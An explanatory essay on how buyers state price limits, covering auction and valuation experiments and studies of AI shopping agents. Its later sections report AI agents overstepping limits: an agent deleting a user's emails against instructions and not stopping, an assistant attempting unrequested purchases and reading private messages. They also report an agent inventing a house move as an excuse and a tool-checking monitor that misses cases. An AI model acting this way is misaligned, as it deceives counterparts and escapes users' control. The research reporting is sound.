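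So for bidders with a little experience, about half the benefit came from watching a replay, even though they had already submitted their bids. By the end, about 40 percent of bids in the plain sealed format were more than €1 above value, compared with less than 20 percent in every other format. The replay may help because someone who entered €90 for an item worth €80 to her sees the price pass €80 while the computer keeps her in the auction.

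Seeing rivals drop out should make no difference when values are private, but it did, and the researchers had no theory to explain why. In an exploratory analysis, participants using the full clock bid more accurately after an auction in which a rival had quit at a price close to the participant's own value.

The first-round results fit Li's theory better. The average bid was €12 to €15 away from value in the three sealed-bid formats, compared with €6 to €10 in the two with live decisions. People who watched replays caught up with that first-round level by their second auction. But someone using a proxy to buy one coffee grinder has no second auction, so the first-round result may be the relevant one for her. The live formats had no early advantage in the unfamiliar auctions, although by then everyone had completed ten standard ones.

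eBay's proxy gives users only part of this feedback, since after a snipe the displayed price may jump once and stop. Simply breaking the decision into smaller questions may not be enough either. Harstad later had bidders go down a list of prices and mark each one acceptable or unacceptable, after which the computer used the highest acceptable price as a sealed bid. They tended to bid too little, with great variation, and the practice helped them less in later second-price auctions than practice with a clock did. A shopping agent that asks "Would you pay $60? $70? $80?" could run into the same problem.

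### Telling people that the truth is best

Explaining the rule is easier than redesigning the auction. In 2015, researchers at Osaka University ran auctions in which three bidders competed for two identical items under an extended version of Vickrey's rule. Everyone first took a 17-question quiz on how the auction worked, and most got every answer right. The researchers then gave some bidders a short note saying they would earn the most by bidding their values, whatever the others did. In the note, they asked bidders to consider whether this was true and left them free to ignore it.

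| | Without the note | With the note |
|---|---|---|
| Bids exactly equal to value | 21% | 47% |
| Bids above value | 63% | 45% |
| Bids below value | 16% | 8% |

The improvement lasted through all 25 rounds. The quiz results suggest that participants knew how the auction set the price, and that their main difficulty was working out that this made honest bidding the best strategy. The note helped people with perfect quiz scores more than it helped the others.

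Some participants may have followed the advice without understanding it. To check, the researchers gave the same note to bidders in an auction where winners paid their own bids, which made the advice false. Truthful bids rose only from 6 to 8 percent. This comparison may understate obedience, because bidders who pay their own bids can easily see that bidding full value leaves them no profit, while bidders under Vickrey's rule have no such obvious reason to ignore the advice. Still, a user who follows good advice can enter the right number without understanding why it is right.

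In experiments on matching procedures, such as those used to assign students to schools, telling participants that honesty was their best strategy made them more truthful, but explaining the procedure in detail made them less truthful.

### How much of the error is misunderstanding

Participants in these auctions had few good reasons to misstate their limits. They knew their values, a computer applied the rule, and no seller could use their bids against them later. Some might have overbid because they enjoyed winning, but Kagel and Levin point out that this should also lead people to overbid in ascending auctions, and they mostly don't after a few rounds. The explanation would work only if people enjoyed winning more in sealed auctions.

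Li's clock reduced the price error by 60 percent in the first five rounds and 65 percent in the next five, with the same values and the same rewards for truthful bidding. It is therefore reasonable to attribute more than half of the error in his sealed auctions to people not seeing what to do. The rest could include carelessness, rough guesses and misunderstandings that the clock didn't clear up. The Osaka note eliminated about a third of the untruthful bids, but more than half of all bids were still untruthful. Li's figures measure the size of errors and the Osaka figure measures their frequency, so they don't show which remedy is stronger. The two can also work together, since advice increased truthful bidding in an ascending version of the Osaka auction too.

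Advice like the Osaka note is safe only when the proxy uses the number as the advice assumes. The same advice would be bad for the $90 buyer in the earlier bargaining example if her agent just submitted her number to the seller.

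## Experiments on people's own valuations: whether there is a stable limit to report

In the laboratory auctions, the experimenter told each bidder what the item was worth. A shopper has to supply that value herself, and she may not have a definite number until somebody asks for one. Researchers can't compare her answer with a known value, so they test whether it is stable. They change something that shouldn't matter, such as a number she is shown first, and see whether her limit changes.

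### Getting a limit from one person

Economists often measure a single buyer's limit with a procedure that Becker, DeGroot and Marschak published in 1964. Suppose a buyer says she would pay up to $30 for a bottle of wine. The experimenter then draws a price at random. If the price is $22, she buys the wine for $22, and if it is $34, she keeps her money. Her number determines whether she buys but not what she pays, so Vickrey's argument for honesty also applies here, with the random price in place of the highest rival bid.

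The penalty for a wrong number is small, though. If every price from zero to R is equally likely, a buyer whose true limit is r and who states b gives up, on average,

(b − r)² / 2R.

With prices of up to $50, a buyer whose limit is $30 loses only 25 cents on average by stating $25 or $35 instead. That gives her a reason to answer honestly, but little reason to work out her exact limit.

Many people also misunderstand the procedure. *Game form recognition in preference elicitation, cognitive abilities and cognitive load* (Drichoutis and Nayga, 2020) describes a test by the economists Timothy Cason and Charles Plott. Students received a card that they could redeem for $2 and named the lowest price at which they would sell it back. If a randomly drawn price was at least that high, they sold the card at the drawn price. Otherwise they redeemed it. The best answer was $2, but only 16.7 percent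 of the students came within five cents of it. Cason and Plott concluded that some students had confused the procedure with a first-price auction, in which they would receive the price they named.

This is a problem for anyone who treats such answers as preferences. If the card had been a mug, a researcher would have recorded a student's $3 as what the mug was worth to him. If a change of wording then led more students to misread the rules, it would look as if the wording had changed how much they valued the mug.

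Later experiments found the same errors but did not confirm that people make them because they mistake the procedure for a first-price auction. Bull, Courty and colleagues (2019), in *Failure of the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism in inexperienced subjects*, broadly replicated the result, but the first-price explanation couldn't also account for behavior in closely related tasks. Drichoutis and Nayga gave 269 students in Athens a card worth €5, with random prices of up to €8. A student who took the procedure for a first-price auction should have asked for €6.50, but Drichoutis and Nayga found no evidence of that mistake. When students had to remember six letters while answering, their prices came closer to random choice, though those who scored well on a reasoning test were largely unaffected.

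The range of possible prices also affects the limits people state, although in theory it shouldn't. Horlick, Palma and Drichoutis (2026), in *BDM Design Elements Pre-Analysis Plan*, report an earlier experiment with a card worth $3. People asked for about $2.68 on average when the random price could go up to $4, $3.41 when it could go up to $6, and $5.45 when the range was wider still. Similarly, shoppers who set their maximum on an app's slider may choose higher limits if the slider runs to $500 than if it stops at $100.

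Drichoutis, Palma and Feldman (2024), in *Incentives and Payment Mechanisms in Preference Elicitation*, also found that errors depended on the price range and the size of the value. People made fewer errors when a second-price auction replaced the random draw. It made no difference whether they were certain to receive their earnings, had a chance of receiving them, or were answering a hypothetical question. The three experiments had more than 3,800 participants in total.

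Because of these errors, an odd average is weak evidence of what people want. A difference between two groups who faced the same procedure is better evidence, since confusion about the rules should affect both groups about equally.

### Anchoring

In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories, with an average retail price of about $70. They didn't mention the prices. Each student first said whether they would buy each product for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then stated the most they would pay for it. Either answer could lead to a real purchase, and the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure was used for the second.

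Students with digits above the median stated limits 57 to 107 percent higher than the others, depending on the product. Students with digits in the top fifth of the class would pay $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, compared with $16 for those in the bottom fifth. Psychologists call the first number an anchor and its effect on later answers anchoring.

The students' rankings were much steadier than their prices. More than 95 percent valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball and the highly rated wine above the ordinary one. Ariely and colleagues call this combination coherent arbitrariness, meaning that a person's first price is partly arbitrary but her later prices are consistent with it. Her limits can form a sensible pattern across many purchases even if a different first price would have led to quite different limits.

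Their next experiment ruled out the possibility that people didn't know the product well enough. They played 132 people an unpleasant 30-second sound, then asked some whether they would hear it again for 10 cents and others whether they would for 50 cents. The participants then stated the lowest payment they would accept to hear it for various lengths of time. The 50-cent group asked for about 60 cents on average, and the 10-cent group asked for about 40. After each answer, the computer asked whether the participant would accept five cents less or five cents more, and pointed out any inconsistency. The difference between the groups remained despite these checks. A proxy could catch typing errors by asking similar questions, but it could miss a limit influenced by a price the person had considered earlier.

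Attempts to repeat these experiments have had mixed results. The last column of the table shows the average price stated by people with above-median anchors divided by the average for the rest. Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2020) calculated these ratios in their own replication, *On the effect of anchoring on valuations when the anchor is transparently uninformative*. The other two replications are *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, 2012) and *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* (Yoon, Fong and Dimoka, 2019).

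| Experiment | Source of the anchor | People | High-anchor price ÷ low-anchor price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ariely and colleagues, six products | Social security number | 55 | 1.71 |
| Fudenberg and colleagues, buying prices | Computer's random number | 78 | 0.99 |
| Yoon and colleagues, buying prices | Social security number or random number | 392 | 1.30 |
| Ioannidis and colleagues, selling prices for wine | Participant's own dice rolls | 316 | 1.05 |

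Ioannidis and colleagues reviewed 19 studies and found that anchors had no effect when people could plainly see that the number was random, but a sizable effect when the number carried information or might have seemed to. In one earlier experiment, about a third of participants thought that the digits of their social security number were informative. This suggests that people were trying to learn something from a number that was in fact uninformative.

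Yoon and colleagues tried both kinds of anchor and concluded that differences in procedure did not explain the conflicting results. Ioannidis and colleagues replied that the instructions in that study did not make clear whether the random number was related to the real price. The sound experiment is also disputed. A later team reported that they could not replicate it, but Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, argued that the new results were entirely consistent with the original. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, which pools 2,601 results from anchoring research of all kinds, partly supports both sides. The overall effect is large, even after a correction for publication bias, but it shrinks or disappears when the anchor is a random number or when people have incentives to answer well.

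Shoppers usually see numbers that could be informative, such as a seller's asking price, a crossed-out "original" price, or a figure suggested by their own agent, rather than plainly random ones. Responding to these numbers can be reasonable. If the shop's grinder really has dropped to $60, B's limit for the used one should fall. But a crossed-out price that nobody ever paid looks informative when it isn't, and anchoring is most reliable under those conditions. Reminding shoppers of past purchases may not protect them, because Yoon and colleagues still found anchoring in an experiment where some participants first thought about what they had spent on similar things.

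The effect may be smaller in ordinary commerce than in the classroom. Ioannidis and colleagues' review includes field experiments in which more than 19,000 customers chose what to pay and saw a higher or lower default amount. The higher defaults raised payments by about 13 percent on average. An effect of that size would move B's $80 limit for the grinder by about $10.

### Stated money and real money

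Shoppers tend to overstate the most they would pay for something when they won't have to buy it. Economists call this hypothetical bias. Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, combined 115 comparisons between hypothetical limits and the limits people stated when they might really have to pay. The hypothetical limits were 21 percent higher on average, though they were lower in 16 of the comparisons.

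Schmidt and Bijmolt's model estimates that people asked directly for their maximum overstate their real limit by 9 percent for everyday convenience goods and 28 percent for specialty goods, which people make a special effort to find. For student-only samples, the model estimates that direct questions about convenience goods understate real limits by 2 percent.

Many marketing researchers recommend an indirect method instead, in which people choose repeatedly among products with different features and prices, and the analyst infers their limits from the choices. Supporters argue that this resembles shopping and draws less attention to price. Schmidt and Bijmolt found that it overstated real limits by about ten percentage points more than direct questions did. One explanation they offer is coherent arbitrariness, in which a person makes the first choice more or less at random and the rest consistently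 with it, so the choices fit together but imply the wrong limit. An agent that replaces "What's your maximum?" with a series of product comparisons may therefore learn how B ranks the products without estimating her limit any more accurately.

Another review, *The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods*, found that hypothetical limits were 3.2 times real ones on average, across 159 comparisons. It assessed contingent valuation, a survey method that researchers often use for public goods such as wildlife protection. Schmidt and Bijmolt's estimate is more useful for shopping because they covered only goods and services that people buy for themselves. They also dropped two extreme comparisons in which the hypothetical figure was eight or nine times the real one.

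Drichoutis and colleagues found no difference between real and hypothetical payment, but the people in their valuation experiments were pricing cards with a printed value. When a gap does appear, it may therefore come from having to decide what something is worth. Someone naming a price for an imaginary purchase does not need to think about what else she would do with the money.

The limit a user gives an agent can be real or hypothetical, depending on when the agent asks. If B says "up to $100" while chatting about coffee, before the agent has found anything to buy, her answer is similar to a survey response. If she approves $100 for a particular grinder, knowing that the agent will pay, the limit is real. The agent shouldn't just divide the first figure by 1.21, because that correction is an average and could easily be wrong for her. It could instead ask again once it has found something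 to buy.

### Buying prices and selling prices

People who own something typically demand more to give it up than other people will pay to get it. The usual explanation is that owners experience selling as a loss. Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler challenged this explanation in 2005, arguing that the gap could arise because participants misunderstand the experimental procedures.

The Athens card, which is worth €5 to everyone, shows how that could happen. A seller who wrongly believes that he will receive the price he names does best to ask for €6.50. A buyer who wrongly believes that she will pay the price she names has an expected gain of (5 − b) × b/8 if she offers b, so she does best to offer €2.50. The same misreading would produce a gap of €4 between people who value the card equally.

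Other researchers have since reported a failed replication of Plott and Zeiler's result. In *Game form misconceptions are not necessary...*, Bartling, Engl and Weber (2015) randomly assigned people to be buyers or sellers and tested whether each one understood the procedure, partly by having them price something with a known cash value. The gap between buyers' and sellers' valuations remained among those who passed. Misunderstanding may still widen the gap in other experiments, but it isn't needed to produce one.

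A buying proxy needs the buying price. An agent that asked B how much money she would want for giving up the grinder, if she already owned it, would probably get too high a limit.

### Limits that move during the sale

The gap also suggests how a limit might rise during an auction. B enters $80, leads for four days and starts planning where the grinder will go. When a rival outbids her, she may feel she is losing the grinder and value it more like an owner would. Rivalry could also raise her limit, if beating the other bidder becomes part of what she is paying for. Such increases are called auction fever.

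It is hard to tell from bid histories whether people bid again because of auction fever or for good reasons, such as the second thoughts of Rasmusen's amplifier buyer. The buying and selling experiments don't settle this either, because their sellers had been given the item, while someone leading an auction only might get it.

Ioannidis and colleagues show that valuations can move when people trade. Their 316 participants each named a selling price for the wine, traded in groups of two or eight, once as buyer and once as seller, and then named a selling price again. People who started in the lower half of their group raised their price by €0.62 on average, and those in the upper half cut theirs by €1.23. The average distance between a person's price and the group's original mean fell from €2.06 to €1.64.

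The prices participants saw in the market clearly affected their valuations. For each extra euro in the bids, asks and sale prices of the others in the group, a person's second valuation was about 35 cents higher, allowing for her first one. She may have been learning what the wine cost in a shop, or she may just have been conforming. The experiment can't distinguish the two, and it had no group that answered twice without trading. Either way, valuations moved toward other people's prices, and since the people who had started high came down, auction fever doesn't explain the change.

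### Which number has authority

Suppose B gave her agent a limit of $80 on Monday. On Friday, with the price at $81 and a minute left, she raises the limit to $95. The formula for the reservation value, r = v − (v′ − p′), gives a partial test of whether she has a good reason for the change. Her limit should rise if she has learned that the grinder comes with spare parts (a higher v) or that the shop has raised its price (a higher p′). It should also rise if she has now considered how often she would use the grinder and values it more as a result. It shouldn't rise because she has been leading since Monday or dislikes the other bidder.

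The last kind of case isn't always a lapse, because some people enjoy winning. If B would still be glad on Saturday to have paid an extra $15 for that pleasure, it belongs in v. A lapse is better defined by her later judgment, as raising her limit for a reason she would reject if she saw it plainly. An agent usually can't observe on Friday whether she would reject it.

There is no special reason to trust the $80 B gave on Monday, when she was calm. She may have been answering hypothetically, in which case it was probably too high, or she may have just seen a low price for something else. Her repeating it on Tuesday would be only weak confirmation, since Ariely and colleagues' findings suggest that people make later answers agree with earlier ones.

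The most defensible rule is for the agent to follow the buyer's latest clear instruction, because it is her money and the agent doesn't know her true limit any better than she does. If there is time, the agent can reasonably show her the earlier figure and ask what has changed. It should not raise the limit itself just because she sounds keen, since her enthusiasm could equally reflect a change of mind or a lapse.

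There should be an exception if B asked for one on Monday, for example by telling the agent to ignore any increase in the final hour, or to accept one only if she names a new fact. The Monday instruction then deserves more weight than the Friday one, because she gave it with the Friday temptation in mind. But if she learned about the spare parts half an hour before the end, ignoring every late increase would make her miss a purchase she had good reason to want. Requiring a new fact avoids this, but she could invent a pretext for raising her limit.

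A request to lower the limit needs less caution, because at worst she misses this grinder, and she can often find another. But if the agent has already placed a binding bid, it may be too late to change it.

### Using a range instead of a number

Ariely and colleagues suggest that a buyer probably has a range of acceptable values and can be influenced only when the price falls within it. She readily buys below the range and readily refuses above it. In their example, a student might be willing to pay somewhere between $5 and $30 for an ordinary bottle of wine. If she agrees to pay $25, that decision becomes a precedent for later ones, although she could as easily have refused.

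Yoon and colleagues found some support for this. Anchors had more effect when they fell among prices people might plausibly pay than when they were extreme. A range would also explain why the same students could reliably rank two wines but not price either.

A range of $70 to $90 for the grinder would give B's agent useful information. In a second-price auction, any bid inside the range gives the same result unless the highest rival bid also falls inside it. If that rival bid is equally likely to be anywhere from $40 to $120, her exact limit matters in only a quarter of auctions. In the rest, the agent can buy or stop without asking her.

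The agent could find the range by asking the buyer up to what price she would buy without hesitating and from what price she would certainly refuse. When the price enters that range, the agent can ask her to decide and give her whatever facts it has, such as what the shop is charging that day. This is also when Rasmusen's bidder would start to think hard about her value. Asking her once is better than asking at every new bid, since each question gives her another chance to get carried away.

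A fixed deadline may leave no time to ask, so the agent needs a fallback. With L and H as the ends of the range and b as the bid, the most B could overpay is b − L, if her limit turns out to have been at the bottom. The most she could forgo is H − b, if it was at the top. Bidding the midpoint, $80, keeps both to $10. If overpaying by a dollar bothers her w times as much as missing a dollar's gain, the two are in balance at

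b = (H + wL) / (1 + w).

For w = 3, the agent should bid $75. B could reasonably choose a high w for a grinder that turns up every week and a lower one for an antique she might not see again.

This helps more when the ranges are narrow. The Amsterdam wine valuations barely moved with the anchor, which suggests that an agent would seldom have to consult those buyers. Among the MBA students, the average limit for the keyboard ran from $16 to $56 depending on the two-digit anchor. If individual students' ranges were nearly that wide, an agent shopping for them would have to ask about most of the keyboards it found. Anchoring may also affect the ends of a range, since B has to come up with them in much the same way as a single maximum. An agent should therefore ask for both ends before it shows her any prices it has chosen.

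## Studies of people instructing agents: what they state and what the agents do with it

House buyers had to decide how much to tell an agent long before software could negotiate for them. Under the traditional US system, every agent in a sale worked for the seller, including the one who helped the buyer look for a house. Curran and Schrag (2000), in *Optimal Agency Relationships in Search Markets*, explain that this agent had to tell the seller whatever the buyer revealed, and commonly earned a percentage of the sale price. Buyers later began to hire their own agents, who must keep what they learn confidential.

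Curran and Schrag modeled how such disclosure affects a market. In a simplified version with a single meeting, the seller names one price, which the buyer accepts or rejects. The house is worth nothing to the seller and between $0 and $100 to the buyer. Half of all buyers are keen and half are lukewarm, with high values more likely among the keen. The seller picks the price that maximizes the price times the chance of a sale. In the table, p is the price as a fraction of $100.

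| What the agent tells the seller | Chance that the buyer accepts p | Best price to ask | Chance of a sale at that price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 − p | $50 | 50% |
| The buyer is keen | 1 − p² | about $58 | 67% |
| The buyer is lukewarm | (1 − p)² | about $33 | 44% |

Because her agent talked, a keen buyer who would have bought anyway pays about $8 more, while a lukewarm buyer pays about $17 less. The share of meetings that end in a sale also rises from 50 to about 56 percent.

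In the full model, a buyer who refuses a price can move on to another house. With the same two kinds of buyer, buyers as a group did better when agents kept what buyers told them confidential. Buyers and sellers together did better when agents disclosed it, because deals came sooner, though other assumptions reverse this combined result. Curran and Schrag think the evidence from actual house sales favors confidentiality, since the studies they cite suggest that deals came faster when buyers had their own agents. One possible explanation they consider is that a buyer may tell more to an agent who can't repeat it, which helps the agent find her a suitable house sooner.

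Bazerman, Neale and colleagues (1992), in *The Effects of Agents and Mediators on Negotiation Outcomes*, found that using an agent raised the selling price and made the talks more likely to end without a deal. A mediator had no effect on the price. Agents took a smaller percentage commission when the two sides' limits were closer together.

A software agent doesn't need a commission, though its operator may take a cut of sales. The agent still receives the buyer's limit and has to select what to disclose to the seller.

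### Ten minutes to price everything

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded people's real belongings on their behalf. In December 2025, the company recruited 69 of its employees and gave each of them $100 to spend. Its Claude model interviewed them about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agents to behave. Sellers gave an asking price and the minimum they would accept. The answers became standing instructions for each person's agent, which posted listings and haggled with the other agents on the company's Slack messaging platform.

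After the interview, the agents bargained and closed deals without consulting the employees or asking for their approval. In the version of the market whose deals were honored, the agents listed more than 500 items and closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The employees then met and swapped the goods.

The interviews took less than ten minutes each and the average participant listed more than seven items, which left less than a minute and a half per item. Participants said what they would pay before they knew what their colleagues were offering, so their stated limits may have been too high, like many of the hypothetical limits that Schmidt and Bijmolt reviewed. Their employer also provided the spending money, which may have made them less careful with it. Anthropic reports no separate measure of what the goods were worth to the participants, so the experiment can't show how close their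 stated limits were to their true ones.

In a conversation, a user can explain how her purchases depend on each other, which a box marked "maximum" doesn't allow. Suppose she would pay up to $60, $70 and $80 for three different bikes but needs only one. Given three separate limits, her agent could buy all three for up to $210, unless she also tells it "I only need one". Nobody could price all 1,023 possible combinations of ten items, so a good interviewer has to find the few facts about combinations that matter.

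One of those facts evidently never came up in Project Deal, where an agent bought its user exactly the same snowboard that he already owned. Claude had in a sense modeled his preferences accurately, which Anthropic found a bit uncanny. But a second identical board is normally worth far less to its owner than the first, so his reservation value for this one was probably low. To avoid the purchase, the agent needed to know that he already owned the board, since a price cap based on how much he liked such snowboards would not have stopped it.

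Follow-up questions might have helped. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations in which a language model played the user. Agents that could consult it earned 13.7 percent more than agents that had only a written description of the user's preferences. An opening consultation alone produced about half of that gain.

### What the agents told the other side

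A participant named Rowan asked for an agent that talked like a down-on-his-luck cowboy. The agent adopted the persona and advertised for a bike, saying it had "up to $100" for the right one. Anthropic had given every participant a $100 budget, so the agent had probably offered Rowan's whole budget as the limit for a single bike.

A seller's agent replied, offering a ten-year-old folding bike in need of repair and suggesting about $75. Rowan's agent countered with $55, the seller's agent proposed $65, and they agreed. A tougher seller could have asked for closer to $100 and waited. We can't tell from one sale whether the seller's agent would have started below $75 if it hadn't read the advertisement.

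Another agent revealed a much smaller limit. Its user, Mikaela, had said it could buy itself a gift for under $5. It offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls and mentioned the $5 limit in the same message.

Neither disclosure did obvious harm, but the market was friendly. The agents were bargaining on behalf of coworkers, and one participant had told his agent that he wanted people to think of him as nice and not as a haggler. Anthropic acknowledges that it didn't make the marketplace especially competitive, and that companies trading through agents would have quite different incentives.

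The agents also added details their users had never given them. In a long exchange about borrowing a dog for a day, one agent apologized for its slow reply and blamed a house move it had made up. An agent could presumably invent a rival offer or a deadline in the same way, and its user would not know unless she read the messages.

### Worse prices that users did not notice

Anthropic ran four copies of the market with the same people, goods and interviews. In two copies, everyone had an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5 instead, a smaller, less capable model. Participants didn't know about this part of the experiment until it was over.

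| | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku |
|---|---|
| Deals per user | about 2 more |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower |

These differences are substantial given that the average price was about $20 and the median $12. In the most striking case, the folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and for $38 when Haiku did. The price estimates compare each item with itself across the four markets, but the agents chose whom to deal with. Anthropic notes that part of Opus's apparent advantage could therefore have come from finding better opportunities rather than from haggling better.

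Participants rated the deals from all four markets before learning which was real. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the set of deals Opus made and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that could easily arise by chance. With so few people, the comparison could have missed a moderate preference for Opus. Still, many participants clearly did not see which agent had served them better.

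A buyer's limit may be part of the reason. If she would have paid $80 for something and her agent gets it for $65, she is $15 better off and has no reason to regret the purchase. But to judge how well her agent bargained, she would also need to know the seller's limit, and she doesn't know that the seller would have taken $50.

### Telling an agent to bargain hard

Some participants asked their agents to negotiate aggressively. One told his agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first" when buying. To find out whether such instructions helped, Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and mark which participants had given them.

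Sellers who told their agents to be tough sold their goods for about $6 more, but their asking prices were also about $26 higher on average. After Anthropic adjusted for asking price, the difference shrank to about $1, which could have been chance. This suggests that the asking price mattered, rather than the instruction to be tough. But people also ask more for better goods, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of a high asking price from the effect of quality.

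Buyers who had asked for aggression paid 56 cents more on average, but this difference, too, could be due to chance. The reported figures imply a 95 percent range from roughly $3.30 less to $4.50 more, so the experiment doesn't rule out a worthwhile saving on a $20 item. The agents did respond to instructions about manner, as the cowboy example showed.

Imas, Lee and Misra, in *Agentic Interactions* (2026), found that users' instructions mattered a great deal. Each participant wrote one set of instructions for a buyer's agent and one for a seller's, and these agents negotiated with other participants' agents over a used Toyota Camry. Every buyer had a reservation value of $22,000, the price they would have to pay a dealer if the negotiation failed, and every seller had a reserve price of $18,000, the trade-in value they would otherwise have to accept.

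Participants earned a bonus equal to the average amount by which their buying and selling agents beat those figures, divided by 1,000. For example, someone whose buying agent paid $19,500 and whose selling agent got $20,500 gained $2,500 in each role and earned $2.50. Everyone had the same goal and the same limits, so differences in taste or need should not have affected the results. Participants could run as many practice negotiations as they liked before submitting their final instructions.

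Imas and colleagues showed participants examples of good and bad instructions. According to Bronevetsky's (2026) notes on a talk by Imas, the bad ones set strict boundaries, such as a minimum or maximum price, and the good ones described goals and a negotiating strategy in detail. A single maximum is enough for eBay's proxy, but in a negotiation it only determines when the agent should walk away. The agent still has to decide what to offer first, how quickly to raise its offer and what reasons to give.

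Outcomes for people with identical goals were at least as spread out as when people negotiated with each other directly. If the agents were neutral instruments, those outcomes should have been similar, apart from the randomness in a language model's replies. Participants' measured characteristics, including gender, personality and negotiating experience, explained about 17 percent of the variation, although the agents had no access to them. A numerical summary of the instructions' wording explained 63 percent. The gender gap ran in the opposite direction from the one in human negotiations, so the agents weren't simply reproducing how their users would have bargained.

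The 63 percent figure shows that the wording predicts the result, but not which words helped. Some evidence on that comes from a larger experiment, the competition described in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), in which participants wrote and refined instructions for agents that then conducted more than 180,000 negotiations. Warm agents did better on every main measure, while dominant ones were especially good at claiming a larger share for their own side. So "be tough" may work for a buyer who cares only about the price, but with worse results on other measures.

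Anthropic acknowledges that its result is somewhat in tension with that of Imas and colleagues. The two also disagree about whether better models help, since Imas's slides report that they made little difference. Both could be right, because the experiments were designed differently. Imas's participants wrote a strategy for one kind of negotiation, tested it and earned money if it worked. In Project Deal, "negotiate hard" was a remark in a short conversation about many different items, and Anthropic's analysis classified each person's instructions only by whether they asked for aggression. A detailed strategy might also partly compensate for a weaker model, though neither experiment tested this directly. If so, the choice of model would matter most to people who give their agents little guidance.

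Two people with the same true limit can therefore pay quite different prices, depending on how well they instruct their agents. *Agentic Interactions* calls this skill "machine fluency" and suggests that it could become a new source of inequality. It also warns of "specification hazard", which arises because no user can foresee every situation. Where the instructions have gaps, the agent follows tendencies from its training that the user can't inspect.

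### Leaving the decision until later

Users in these experiments could not intervene once the bargaining began. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) criticizes earlier work, including that of Imas and colleagues, for leaving out how much control a user keeps. A buyer who doesn't trust her instructions could ask the agent to check with her before it spends anything, but her decision then depends on how carefully she reads the agent's question.

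Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested three ways of keeping that control. Each of the 113 participants, all US residents from outside the software industry, supervised an imaginary assistant through the same scripted day of email, errands and a trip to the airport. The assistant attempted 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, including adding $12 travel insurance, buying a $25 lounge pass and reading private messages.

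One group approved or refused every action. In another, a language model had let eight harmless actions through and sent the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participant. People in the last group set standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

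| | Approve everything | Model reviews first | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Questions per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Average time, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Approved the $12 insurance when asked | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Approved the $25 lounge pass when asked | 32% | 39% | 61% |

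The standing rules protected people least, even though they were the only design in which users set their own boundaries in advance. After adjustment for differences between the actions, the rules group blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group that had to approve every action (95 percent interval 8.1 to 32.1), which means it let through about 1.4 more unwanted actions per person. The rules group also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with the model reviewer, but that difference was not statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

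Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, including 31 of the 35 about money, which put off the decision until the assistant was about to act. When asked, they mostly said yes. Of the 148 cases of overreach that went ahead in this group, the user had approved 133, and the other 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules.

Participants often contradicted what they had said before the day began. In the rules group, 56 of the questions were about overreach that the person had earlier said the assistant should never commit, and in 24 of those cases the person approved it anyway. Yan did not collect people's reasons, so the later answer could reflect a better understanding of the case or a careless click, as with a limit that moves during an auction.

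It is also unclear why this group approved more than the others. Fatigue probably isn't the reason, because they answered far fewer questions than the group asked to approve everything. Selection could explain part of the gap in some categories, since people who had chosen "never" didn't see the question, but it can't explain the gap in purchases. Even if all four people without an "ask" rule for money had refused the insurance, 19 of 35 (54 percent) would have accepted it, compared with 35 percent in the group asked to approve everything. Perhaps people who have just written rules assume that anything the rules let through is probably fine.

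Participants in the experiment had none of their own money at stake, which made it easy to agree to $12 of hypothetical insurance. Yan also recruited extra people for the rules group after random assignment had ended. The original random sample showed a similar gap of 25 points, but it had only 16 people in the rules group.

More importantly for reservation values, the rules contained no prices. Spending was a single category that covered both the ride the user had asked for and the lounge pass she hadn't. "Never" would have blocked the ride and "allow" would have let the assistant buy the extras, so "ask" was a sensible choice. A price cap would have helped only a little. With a limit of $20 per purchase, the assistant could not have bought the lounge pass but could still have added the insurance. A cap low enough to stop the insurance would probably have stopped the ride too. To prevent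 both extras, the user would have had to say what the money was for as well as how much the assistant could spend.

The software also has to follow a firm rule. Yan mentions an AI safety researcher who had told her agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her inbox anyway, and it didn't stop when she told it to. The usual remedy is a separate program that checks each action before it happens, but that program has to recognize what the action does. Yan built one in which a language model sorted software tools into categories by their names and descriptions. In simulated tests of a "never" rule for each category, it missed 14 percent of the tools it should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4 percent of the others. Sending doubtful cases to the user cut the misses to 11 percent but raised needless interruptions to 7 percent. Given how people answered such questions in the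 main experiment, users would also have let some of these cases through.

Participants in all three groups felt about equally in control, just as Project Deal's users rated their deals about equally fair whichever model had made them. User satisfaction is evidently a poor measure of whether an agent stayed within its instructions or paid too much.

Yan suggests that an agent could learn from repeated answers and propose narrower rules for the user to confirm. After several approved rides, for example, it might offer to book any ride under $40 without asking. The user could then build price limits from real decisions, which is easier than inventing them in an interview. But the agent would also learn from careless approvals. More than half of the people in the rules group who saw the question approved the insurance, and an agent that treated those approvals as real preferences would soon offer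 to buy it for them every time.

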